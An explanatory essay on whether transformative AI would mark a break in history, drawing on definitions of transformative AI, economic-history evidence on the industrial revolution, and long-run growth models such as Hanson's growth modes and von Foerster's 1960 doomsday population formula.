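# Will transformative AI be a break in human history, and can anyone forecast the world fifty years ahead?

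## What would it mean for AI to be a break in history?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought. Some researchers expect advanced AI to change the course of history as much as farming did from about ten thousand years ago, or industry did from the eighteenth century. Others expect it to be a major but ordinary technology, comparable to electricity or the car. They disagree about whether AI will bring a *break*, a lasting change in the course of history after which earlier trends no longer describe how the world develops. There is also an older dispute over whether anyone can say much about the world fifty years ahead.

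The answer to each question affects the answer to the other. The claim that AI will bring a break by the 2070s is itself a forecast made decades ahead, so anyone who distrusts such forecasts in general has a reason to distrust this one. If the break does come, it will end the trends on which most other fifty-year forecasts rest. Someone can still hold both that a break is likely and that nobody can describe what would follow, but only if the arrival of a break is easier to foresee than its results, and that needs an argument. Distrust of long-range forecasts is also a reason to doubt the opposite view, that the economy of the 2070s will grow about as fast as today's.

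Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the timing of what he called transformative AI had many features of questions that are "nearly impossible to forecast", yet he put its chance of arriving within twenty years at 10% or more. He considered that figure moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would not put the chance below 1%. Almost any outcome by 2036 would be consistent with so loose an estimate, but it was enough for his purpose, which was to help a charitable foundation choose its causes.

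### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky's short definition is AI that sets off a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. Since this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
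- AI systems could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
- A technology that is itself built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the transition.

Karnofsky points out that neither definition strictly implies the other. If machines could do most jobs but the law kept them out of most workplaces, they would meet the detailed definition even though no transition had happened.

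Neither definition requires a humanlike mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Karnofsky wanted a wider term that would also cover a system that is brilliant at reading scientific papers and designing experiments but poor at most other things.

The foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), later found that most people who read the short definition took it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" that technology writers often announce. It responded with a chart of six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, on which the changes that followed the first industrial revolution are far larger than those around the Black Death, the scientific revolution and the two world wars. In a footnote, the foundation added that the effects of the industrial revolution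 may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of them had yet to arrive. This makes any break harder to date. If AI follows that pattern, the decisive developments could come well before they show up in economic statistics, and people living through those years might not be able to tell.

Meanwhile, people had begun to use the word "transformative" more widely and more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four definitions, one of which covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. They proposed practically irreversible change as the common core, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. They defined three levels of such change by how broad and how extreme it is.

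*Narrowly transformative* AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. *Transformative* AI changes most of the important aspects of life, as electricity did. Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, which is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. *Radically transformative* AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Only the radical level matches what Karnofsky meant by "transformative", so the word is used for two very different sizes of change. The table applies the definitions to four imagined cases.

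| Imagined case | Short definition (2016) | Detailed definition (2016) | Level in the 2019 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms alter warfare for good and little else | No | No | Narrowly transformative |
| AI raises productivity in most industries, as electricity did | No | No | Transformative |
| AI could do most jobs at human cost, but the law keeps it out | No | Yes | Radically transformative, because the levels turn on potential |
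| AI scientists invent what drives a new industrial revolution | Yes | Yes | Radically transformative |

Economists have since adopted the term and changed its meaning again. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes a September 2025 conference whose speakers had to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and means millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest human minds in virtually every field and work 10 to 100 times faster. This assumption specifies what the machines can do, but not how they would affect the economy. The claim that "transformative AI will transform the economy" is therefore a disputed hypothesis in the economists' usage, whereas it is true by definition under Karnofsky's short definition.

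Estimates of the chance of "transformative" AI depend heavily on where the threshold is set. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts using a scale that ranks electricity as a "technology of the century", agriculture as a "technology of the millennium", and the rise of humans above both. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity by 2040, a 24% chance that it will rank with agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. By these estimates, the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is about 70% if the threshold is electricity and about 35% if it is agriculture. Even the higher threshold is lower than Karnofsky's, since a description of the millennium level quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who reports the survey's first round, includes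 the printing press alongside the Industrial Revolution.

### Four things a break could be

People who argue about a break often have different events in mind, and at least four are worth keeping apart.

A break can mean **a jump in performance**, in which a technology leaps far above its own earlier trend. Researchers usually call this a *discontinuity* and often express its size as the number of years of progress, at the old pace, that arrived at once. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. The Hiroshima bomb released thousands of times as much energy as its own weight in TNT. Nuclear weapons changed international politics permanently, but the world economy did not start growing at a new rate. Makrehchi (2025) observes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that for most people, life went on under deterrence and treaties.

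**A lasting rise in the growth rate.** The growth rate here is that of gross world product, the total value of goods and services that the world produces in a year. Growth at a constant percentage rate is *exponential*, meaning that the economy doubles in the same number of years each time. At a rate *g*, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, and the economy grows by a factor of (1 + *g*)⁵⁰ over fifty years. At 3% a year, it doubles every 23 years and is about 4.4 times as large after fifty. At 30%, it doubles every 2.6 years and is about 500,000 times as large after fifty. Ten times the growth rate makes the final economy more than 100,000 times as large because it doubles about nineteen times in fifty years instead of about twice.

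A break is therefore a change in the growth rate, so steady exponential growth does not count as one. Growth is called hyperbolic when its percentage rate keeps rising as the economy gets larger. Even a modest change in the rate matters over fifty years. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists a 2023 estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. If that were added to 3% growth for fifty years, the economy would reach about nine times its starting size instead of 4.4 times, though few people would compare that to the invention of farming.

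Economic growth can speed up gradually. In estimates by the economic historian N. F. R. Crafts, reproduced by Econlib, British income per person rose slowly from about $400 in 1760 to $430 in 1800, then reached $800 in 1860 (all in 1970 dollars).

**AI could change who or what makes decisions.** Choices that people now make could pass to AI systems, or to whoever controls them. A chapter by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig in Agrawal and colleagues' volume describes one way this could happen. Economists have long held that markets beat central planning because knowledge of local conditions is spread among millions of people. If AI can extract and process that knowledge, central decisions could become more efficient than dispersed ones. A government or company might then take over many choices, even if growth stayed at 3% or fell. The industrial revolution, by contrast, raised growth but left all decisions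 to people. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists economic growth and decision-making power as separate problems.

**A world that people of today would not recognise.** This is the vaguest of the four, since it depends on who is looking and has no agreed measure. Its extreme form is the "singularity" of the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, a point past which human affairs as we know them end. Many economists think the world could change this much without unprecedented economic growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Autonomous researchers would finish years of work in months or days, and robots could help in any home or factory. A visitor from 2016 would find that world bewildering.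 Yet in this scenario the economists forecast annual American growth of only 3.5% by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force, compared with 62% now. Both figures have parallels in the twentieth century.

That forecast shows that informed people think extraordinary machines are compatible with ordinary growth figures, but it is a judgement about a hypothetical, so it cannot show that growth *would* stay ordinary. Part of the gap between the machines and the figures could also come from how growth is measured. A chapter by Coyle and Poquiz in Agrawal and colleagues' volume discusses how gross domestic product misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services, so a large change in how people live might have only a small effect on it.

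### Is the dispute about AI or about history?

Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think that the argument over whether AI will be a break in history is less about AI than it seems. Their 2025 paper, *Making AI Inevitable*, divides the participants into *transformationalists*, who expect AGI to arrive and profoundly change society, and *sceptics*, who doubt that AI can or will meet these expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how certain its members claim to be.

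Strong transformationalists, of whom the inventor Ray Kurzweil is the main example, hold that the change is inevitable. Kurzweil grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, rising fast and then levelling off, but argues that each new technology starts a steeper curve on top of the last, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider the change probable if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

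Weak sceptics accept long-range prediction but dispute the shape of the curve. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks the apparent exponential is the middle of one large S-curve. Modis's own curves can fail too. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. Strong sceptics reject long-range prediction altogether. The philosopher Margaret Boden doubts that anyone should be making such predictions, and the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

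This classification is useful here mainly because it sorts people by their view of forecasting as well as their view of AI. A weak sceptic can predict that the 2070s will look much like a richer version of today, but a strong sceptic can't consistently do so, because if nobody can make long-range predictions about technology, nobody can rule out a break.

Fisher and Severini argue more broadly that the camps differ over three questions that science cannot settle. The first is whether intelligence outside a living brain is possible and whether we could recognise it. The second is over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology. The third is whether innovation will outrun its *bottlenecks*, the tasks or inputs that cannot be sped up and so hold back everything that depends on them. They quote participants who partly agree, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern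 AI, who has put his own worry down to being "mildly depressed".

The claim is most convincing on the span of time, because no experiment on an AI system will settle whether the last two centuries or the last ten thousand years are the right guide to the next fifty. It is weaker on non-biological intelligence and bottlenecks. A break in Karnofsky's sense needs machines that do certain work, whether or not philosophers agree to call them intelligent, so much of the question about non-biological intelligence is irrelevant. The question about bottlenecks is at least partly empirical, since Fisher and Severini themselves cite measurements, including the finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

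One way to test the claim is to see whether people still disagree when they assume the same AI progress. Karger and colleagues did roughly this by asking economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each scenario. This let them separate disagreement over how fast AI will advance from disagreement over what it would do to the economy. Among the experts, most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes was over the economic effects, contrary to a view that Karger and colleagues attribute to Cunningham. Agreeing on how fast AI will advance would therefore leave most of the dispute unresolved, which is half of what Fisher and Severini say.

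How quickly firms adopt a tool and how much one slow task holds back the rest are economic quantities, so it does not follow that what remains is philosophy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares Acemoglu's estimate of a total productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios in which the economy grows by 18% a year. It attributes the gap to three questions for which relevant data already exist, the first being which jobs AI can automate. Still, some of the economics rests on a view of history. When the economists in Karger and colleagues' study explained why they expected no large departure from trend, they cited historical base rates (how often such things have happened before) and the record of earlier general-purpose technologies, along with practical obstacles such as infrastructure.

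The most direct evidence against Fisher and Severini would be transformationalists and sceptics moving towards the same forecast as new facts arrive. Makrehchi proposes tests that could supply such facts, such as whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, and whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or break down within months. He attaches no numbers to them, so each camp could probably interpret a middling result in its own way.

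Views have shifted only slightly so far. Among panellists who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's question in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts' average expected rank for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-point scale, where electricity is 8 and agriculture 9. Forecasters with strong records moved further, from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed an already small gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. Kurzweil and Modis have argued for years without converging. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off, and the evidence to settle that won't be available until the curves level off.

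## How large a break was the industrial revolution, and did anyone see it coming?

The industrial revolution usually means the changes that began in Britain between about 1760 and 1830, when coal, steam engines and factories started to replace wood, muscle and workshops. Economic historians agree that these changes led to a world unlike any before it, but they disagree about when growth began and whether it sped up suddenly. Both questions matter for recognising a break in advance.

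### The size of the change

Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, gathered measures like those Open Philanthropy charted, going back to 1000 BCE, and likewise found no other change of this size. He used the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output per head, which rise at least 33-fold between 1800 and 2000. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports a smaller rise, nearly 14-fold (1,271%), between 1820 and 2020. Economists know modern incomes fairly well, so most of this gap must come from different estimates of incomes at the start. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, examine one source of error, the choice of benchmark for comparing income levels between countries.

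Energy use is harder to compare across the world. The historian Ian Morris, whose estimates Muehlhauser used, covered only the leading regions of East and West, where energy use per person rose slowly for millennia and then sharply just after 1800. In *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian E. A. Wrigley (2003) explains that plants supplied almost all the food, heat and muscle power of pre-industrial societies but capture only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the sunlight that reaches them. He estimates that plants could have supplied the United Kingdom with at most about 40 million tons of coal equivalent a year, while British mines produced seven times that amount in 1913.

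| Measure | Before | After | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output per head, DeLong (1990 dollars) | 90–200 up to 1800 | 679 in 1900; 6,539 in 2000 | Early incomes are rough guesses |
| World output per head, Maddison Project (1820 = 100) | 100 in 1820 | 1,371 in 2020 | Depends on the benchmark |
| World life expectancy at birth | 25–30 years | About 66 years in 2000 | No continuous early record |
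| World population | About 1 billion in 1800 | About 6 billion in 2000 | Few countries held censuses in 1800 |
| British energy supply (coal equivalent a year) | At most 40 million tons, from plants | 287 million tons in 1913, from coal alone | The first figure is a theoretical maximum |

Muehlhauser acknowledges that he found no usable long-run measure of happiness or social ties, and that he drew life expectancy before 1800 as a gently rising line because historians think it stayed within a narrow range. He also thinks it quite plausible that the industrial revolution was not the main cause of the improvements that followed it.

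Errors in the historical record may well hide some early progress, but they can't have created the bend in these curves. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, worried that the bend might be an illusion, because errors probably grow as historians look further back, and slow early growth could be too small to detect. Steady exponential growth would then look flat for most of history. But a 14-fold rise over two centuries is growth of about 1.3% a year. If incomes had always grown at that rate, the average income in 1320 would have been about one seven-hundredth of that in 1820, which is too little to live on. Growth must therefore have been far slower at some earlier time.

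### Did it happen suddenly?

In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first thorough attempt to measure the whole British economy over this period. They found that growth accelerated sharply after about 1785 and estimated that output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831. Two decades later, N. F. R. Crafts and C. Knick Harley revised these estimates downwards. Crafts's figures imply a rise of only 29% over the same period. He estimated that output per head grew by 0.01% a year from 1760 to 1780, 0.35% from 1780 to 1801 and 0.52% from 1801 to 1831. At 0.35% a year, income takes about two centuries to double. Over a working life of forty years, average income would rise by 15%, a gain that a run of bad harvests could easily have hidden.

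The revision lowered estimates of Britain's growth but left estimates for the mid-nineteenth century almost unchanged, so Britain must have started richer. Wrigley reports that Crafts's figures imply an economy in 1760 about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had estimated. Much of Britain's lead over its neighbours therefore dated from before the steam engine had much use outside mines.

The whole economy could grow slowly even while a few industries grew fast. Wrigley cites a calculation by Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, in which a modern sector makes up 10% of an economy and grows at 4% a year while everything else grows at 1%. The modern sector takes 74 years to reach half of the total, and even then the whole economy grows at only 2.5%. Later work has mostly agreed that the change was gradual. *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2023)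 again found that productivity growth was very slow to accelerate and peaked in the third quarters of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

If British growth was already under way by 1760, when did it start? Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to answer this with two of the best-recorded series in English history, population and the real wages of unskilled building workers (that is, wages adjusted for prices). Their data run from 1250 to the 1860s. They start from a simple model in which the amount of land is fixed:

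*W* = (1 − α) *A* (*Z* / *L*)^α

Here *W* is the real wage, *A* is productivity, *Z* is land and *L* is the number of workers. When population grows, more people share the same land, so each extra worker produces less and wages fall. The number α measures the strength of this effect. Once we know α, we can use wages and population to work out how productivity changed.

The Black Death of 1348 can be used to estimate α, roughly the percentage by which wages rise when the population falls by 1%, because it cut the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70. The comparison skips the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level.

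Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population recovered over the next century and a half, and wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. During the seventeenth century, however, England began to support more people without the fall in wages that the old pattern would have produced. Bouscasse and colleagues take this as the start of sustained productivity growth. They put the most likely date at 1600, though their simple model leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that the change came after 1680.

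Their estimates of how fast productivity grew depend on what else the model includes:

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | About 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% a decade (2 to 9) | 19% a decade (17 to 22) |
| Adds capital, such as buildings and machines | 0% | 3% (1 to 5) | 16% (11 to 20) |
| Also lets land become less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

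The brackets show 95% ranges. In the first version, growth after 1810 is nearly five times as fast as before, and the ranges are far apart. In the third, which Bouscasse and colleagues prefer, growth rises by much less and the ranges overlap. All three versions describe the same wages and population, but they differ in whether the escape from dependence on land counts as productivity growth or as a separate change in the structure of the economy. Bouscasse and colleagues say this choice depends on how detailed a model one wants. Since the escape from land is a large part of what people mean by the industrial revolution, the 5% figure understates how much changed after 1810, even if it is the better measure of productivity.

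Other economists have reached different results. Gregory Clark, who compiled the wage series, estimates that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in output per person from 1270 onwards. The wage method also assumes that employers competed for labour, which is doubtful for medieval England, and its results are sensitive to how many days people worked. When Bouscasse and colleagues allow for longer working years after 1600, their two later growth rates rise to 3% and 6% a decade, though the starting date stays the same. English growth was probably under way well before 1760, since the Crafts revision supports this with different data, but the exact date of 1600 is less certain.

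### Can a break take a century?

Some historians have concluded that there was no revolution to explain. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, describes a growing number of critics who find the term too vague or otherwise unhelpful, "a concept too many". Wrigley accepts that change was slow but thinks it would be absurd to have no name for it. He argues that the period was remarkable because growth did not stop.

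His evidence is a comparison with the Netherlands. In 1700, 34% of Dutch people lived in towns of at least 5,000, and about 40% of the Dutch labour force worked in farming. England reached the same share in farming only around 1800, when 27.5% of its people lived in towns. Dutch incomes may have been 30% to 40% above English ones in the late seventeenth century. But Dutch growth then slowed, and by 1800 the urban share had fallen below 30%. A sensible observer in 1780 would have expected England's economy to level off in the same way.

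England's population was also growing by about 1.7% a year in the early nineteenth century, fast enough to double in just over forty years. With the simple model's α of 0.70, that growth alone would have cut wages by about 11% a decade. Output per head kept rising anyway, which was a sign of something new even though the growth figures look unimpressive.

The industrial revolution easily counts as a break, since a break has to last but does not have to be quick. British output per head grew by about 0.3% a year in the early eighteenth century, and figures from Angus Maddison that Wrigley cites imply about 1.25% a year between 1820 and 1870. World growth picked up even later. The old trend did give way, but not in any single decade.

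If a break can take from 1600 to 1870, almost any large change can be called one after the fact, and a forecast of a break becomes hard to prove wrong. Someone who predicts that AI will bring a change "like the industrial revolution" should say whether they mean its eventual size or its speed, since most of a change that matched both would happen after the 2070s.

The shift to farming was even slower. People in the Near East began to live from crops and herds rather than wild food more than ten thousand years ago, other regions made the change independently over the following millennia, and farming reached Britain only around 4000 BCE. It allowed far larger and more settled populations, and eventually cities and states. Muehlhauser names it as the best rival to the industrial revolution but leaves it out of his comparison because the data are so limited. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky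 guesses that quality of life fell noticeably as farming spread, with more people living under strict hierarchy or in slavery, though he says better estimates of prehistoric life expectancy could quickly change his mind. Theories of successive growth modes (long periods of roughly steady growth) treat the two breaks as points on one curve, which is risky because industry transformed income and health, while farming mainly changed how many people there were and how they lived together.

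### What the economists of the time expected

In an article for VoxEU, Wrigley notes that the best-informed people living through the industrial revolution "firmly dismissed the possibility of such a transformation". He means Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the founders of classical economics, who wrote in Britain between the 1770s and the 1810s.

Smith expected growth to slow as a country used up its good investments, and he saw evidence for this in interest rates. The English government could borrow at 3% in peacetime and the richer Dutch at 2%, which suggested to him that Holland was running out of profitable investments. He thought a country that had acquired its "full complement of riches" would stop growing and have low wages and low profits. He believed Holland was close to that point and that England would get there too.

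Malthus argued in 1798 that unchecked population grows exponentially, while food supply can grow at most linearly. Ricardo explained why food supply could not keep up. As a population grows, farmers must either farm poorer land or put more work into the land they have, and each extra worker adds less than the one before. In the long run this lowers both wages and profits. Ricardo thought the result was permanent because the laws of nature limited what land could produce.

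The argument applied to more than food. Land also provided wood for fuel and building, fodder for horses, and the wool and leather that much of industry used. An ironmaster who wanted to expand needed more charcoal, which came from woods on land that could have fed his workers. Longer trade routes needed more horses, which ate fodder grown on land that could have supported cows. Each expansion therefore made the next one harder. As late as the mid-nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill still worried that manufacturing would run into the same limit, though he saw some reasons for hope.

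Smith named a neighbouring country that he thought had nearly reached the end of growth. This is hard to reconcile with the view of some historians of economics that the end of growth was so remote for the classical writers that it may have been little more than an analytical device, rather than a forecast.

The argument was good and fitted every economy up to then, but it failed because coal offered a way round the limit on land. A field or a wood can supply only what grows in a year or a century, whereas a coal seam holds the growth of millions of years. Wrigley quotes an estimate that each ton of coal burned in a year supplied as much energy as one hectare of woodland. British mines produced over 20 million tons a year in the early nineteenth century, so replacing that coal with wood would have taken a forest about as large as Great Britain.

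The classical economists knew about coal and steam engines, but they had no reason to think that the two together would undo their argument that land limits growth. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, using figures that Wrigley quotes, puts the growth of English coal use at about 1.7% a year from 1560 to 1800. Coal had overtaken firewood by the early seventeenth century, long before Smith was born. For most of that time, though, people used coal only for heat, so it could replace firewood but not horses. Coal began to free the rest of the economy from the land only when engineers learned to turn heat into motion efficiently and to use that motion in many industries.

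The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, was more hopeful. In a sketch of human progress published in 1795, he argued that knowledge had no fixed limit, that smaller plots would come to feed more people, and that lives would grow much longer. Malthus wrote his essay partly to refute him. Condorcet was closer to the truth on these points, but his case rested on a general faith in reason, and he gave neither a rate of growth nor a mechanism like coal. Charles Babbage, who designed early computing machines, came nearer to a mechanism. In his 1832 book on machinery and manufactures, he expected science to keep adding to human power and suggested tides and volcanic heat as sources of energy if coal ran out. But by then there were already factories he could visit. Neither man clearly foresaw the industrial revolution in any detail, though Condorcet's sketch shows that it was at least possible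 to imagine a very different future.

### What one missed revolution proves

The failure of Smith, Malthus and Ricardo to foresee the industrial revolution is good evidence that able people can live through the start of a break without noticing it. It is also good evidence that a well-supported argument for a limit to growth can fail when someone finds a substitute for the scarce input. We should therefore be cautious about ruling out a break because of today's bottlenecks.

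The three economists' mistake is much weaker evidence that breaks can't be foreseen. They shared one premise about land, so their errors weren't independent. None of them gave a probability or a date, so nobody can tell how confident they were. Nor does one missed break show how often people predict breaks that never come. Without a count of those false predictions, the fact that experts once wrongly dismissed a break is no reason to give predictions of one more credence.

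A forecast would also have depended on which trend the forecaster extended. Wages and output per head gave almost no warning, but coal gave more. Someone in the 1810s who extended coal's growth of 1.7% a year would have expected British output of about 100 million tons in 1913. That is only a third of what the mines produced, but well beyond the fuel the land could have supplied. Coal looks like the right series only in hindsight, though, and a forecaster in the 1810s could just as reasonably have extended Dutch interest rates.

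## Does the long record of world growth point to another break?

A forecaster in the 1810s could have reached opposite conclusions from British coal and Dutch interest rates, partly because each series covered one country for a century or two. Economists have since estimated gross world product going back ten thousand years or more, and found that growth has sped up enormously. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings may have taken millennia.

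People disagree about how world growth sped up. It may have jumped a few times between long steady periods, or it may have accelerated all along, with farming and industry as small deviations from a single curve. If either pattern continues, growth will become far faster than it is today.

Nobody measured output in 10,000 BCE. In his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, where he worked, Roodman explains that his starting figure, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until 1800, so estimates of earlier output are mostly population estimates multiplied by a near-constant, and the population estimates are rough. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many economists use, admitted that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

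### A few large jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson interprets the record as a series of growth modes. He fits two million years of world output with a handful of exponential curves, added or blended together, each with its own fixed doubling time. A fast curve that starts from almost nothing has little effect on total output for a long time, then overtakes the slower ones and determines how fast the whole economy grows.

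World output doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up roughly 280-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second, which Hanson summarizes as about a hundredfold each time. He also found that each mode of growth multiplied world output a few hundredfold before the next replaced it. At the industrial pace, a 256-fold rise takes eight doublings, or 120 years.

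If this pattern holds, a new growth mode is nearly due. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message posted in June 1998, Hanson put the change within "the next 50 years or so" and the new mode's doubling time between one month and four years. By 2000 he was writing of a doubling time measured in days, though he thought the data only weakly suggested it.

These estimates differ greatly in how much warning they would give. A new sector that doubled every 55 days (a hundredth of 15 years) would produce about 1% as much as the old economy one year before matching it, and about 0.01% two years before. Annual statistics would barely register it in time. If the sector instead doubled every four years while the old economy kept doubling every 15, it would reach 1% about 36 years before matching the old economy, giving economists decades to debate it.

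Hanson has evidence from only two transitions, which is an obvious weakness. He also found that a sum of four exponentials fits about as well as a more flexible combination of three, so we can't tell from the data how many growth modes there have been. In the three-mode version, the industrial revolution was the smoother transition because industry worked alongside farming, whereas farming had replaced hunting. A third transition could resemble either of these or neither.

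Roodman points out that the model, taken literally, implies that the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but was too small to see. Few people would defend that as history. The curves show when growth changed but do not explain why.

### One long acceleration

The rival reading does have an explanation, which the economist Michael Kremer set out in 1993, building on earlier work by the demographer Ronald Lee. More people have more ideas. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number can use the idea of a plough, so a larger population makes more discoveries and all its members can use each one. Better methods then produce more food from the same land. In a society near subsistence, the extra food supports more children rather than raising incomes, and the larger population then has still more ideas.

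Kremer tested this on population estimates reaching back a million years and found that the growth rate rose with population size. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Eurasia and Africa together had the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and when European ships reconnected them, their levels of technology ranked in the same order. The loop predicts this ranking, but with so few cases, differences in crops, animals and climate could also explain it.

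The same logic applies to output. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output grows fourfold, to four units. In the next generation the economy has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows from two units to six, and output grows ninefold, to 36.

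Some short algebra shows where this leads. Under exponential growth, the rate of change of a population *N* is d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, and the growth rate *a* never changes. If the growth rate instead rises with size, as *aN*^*k*, the equation becomes

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^(1+*k*)

To solve it, put everything that involves *N* on one side:

*N*^(−1−*k*) d*N* = *a* d*t*

Then add up both sides from the start, when the population is *N*₀, to time *t*:

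(*N*₀^(−*k*) − *N*^(−*k*)) / *k* = *at*

Rearranging gives the population at any time:

*N* = (*N*₀^(−*k*) − *kat*)^(−1/*k*)

If *k* is above zero, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at *t** = 1/(*kaN*₀^*k*), when *N* becomes infinite. Since *aN*₀^*k* is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1 divided by the product of *k* and the current growth rate. With *k* equal to 1, a population growing at 1.5% a year would become infinite in about 67 years. With *k* at zero, growth is exponential and *N* never becomes infinite.

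When *k* is 1, the curve is a hyperbola, which is why people call this kind of growth hyperbolic. The population then doubles each time half of the remaining time passes.

### Infinite population on a Friday

In *Doomsday*, published in November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department used this equation to calculate when the human population would become infinite. They disagreed with biologists about how human populations grow. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off. But the three argued that because people can talk to one another, a larger population might cope better with nature than a small one.

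They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, threw out any that seemed to copy one another, and looked for the curve that came closest to the rest. In billions, it was

*N* = 179 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

which corresponds to a *k* of about 1.01. The estimates typically missed the curve by 7%. Charlemagne, they reckoned, could have used the method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30.

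The 0.87 falls on 13 November, Heinz von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, explained the joke in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and added that the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Roodman suspects that the three chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other numbers to it. Von Foerster used the equation to get people's attention, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, and did not expect an infinite population.

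The table sets the formula's output against United Nations population estimates, both rounded.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 56% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | More than three times too high |

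For over thirty years this was a good forecast. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* recalls that the demographer Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that events would prove it unreliable in record time. He was wrong. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. But a forecaster who trusted the formula in 1960 would have been off by 12% after forty years and 56% after fifty.

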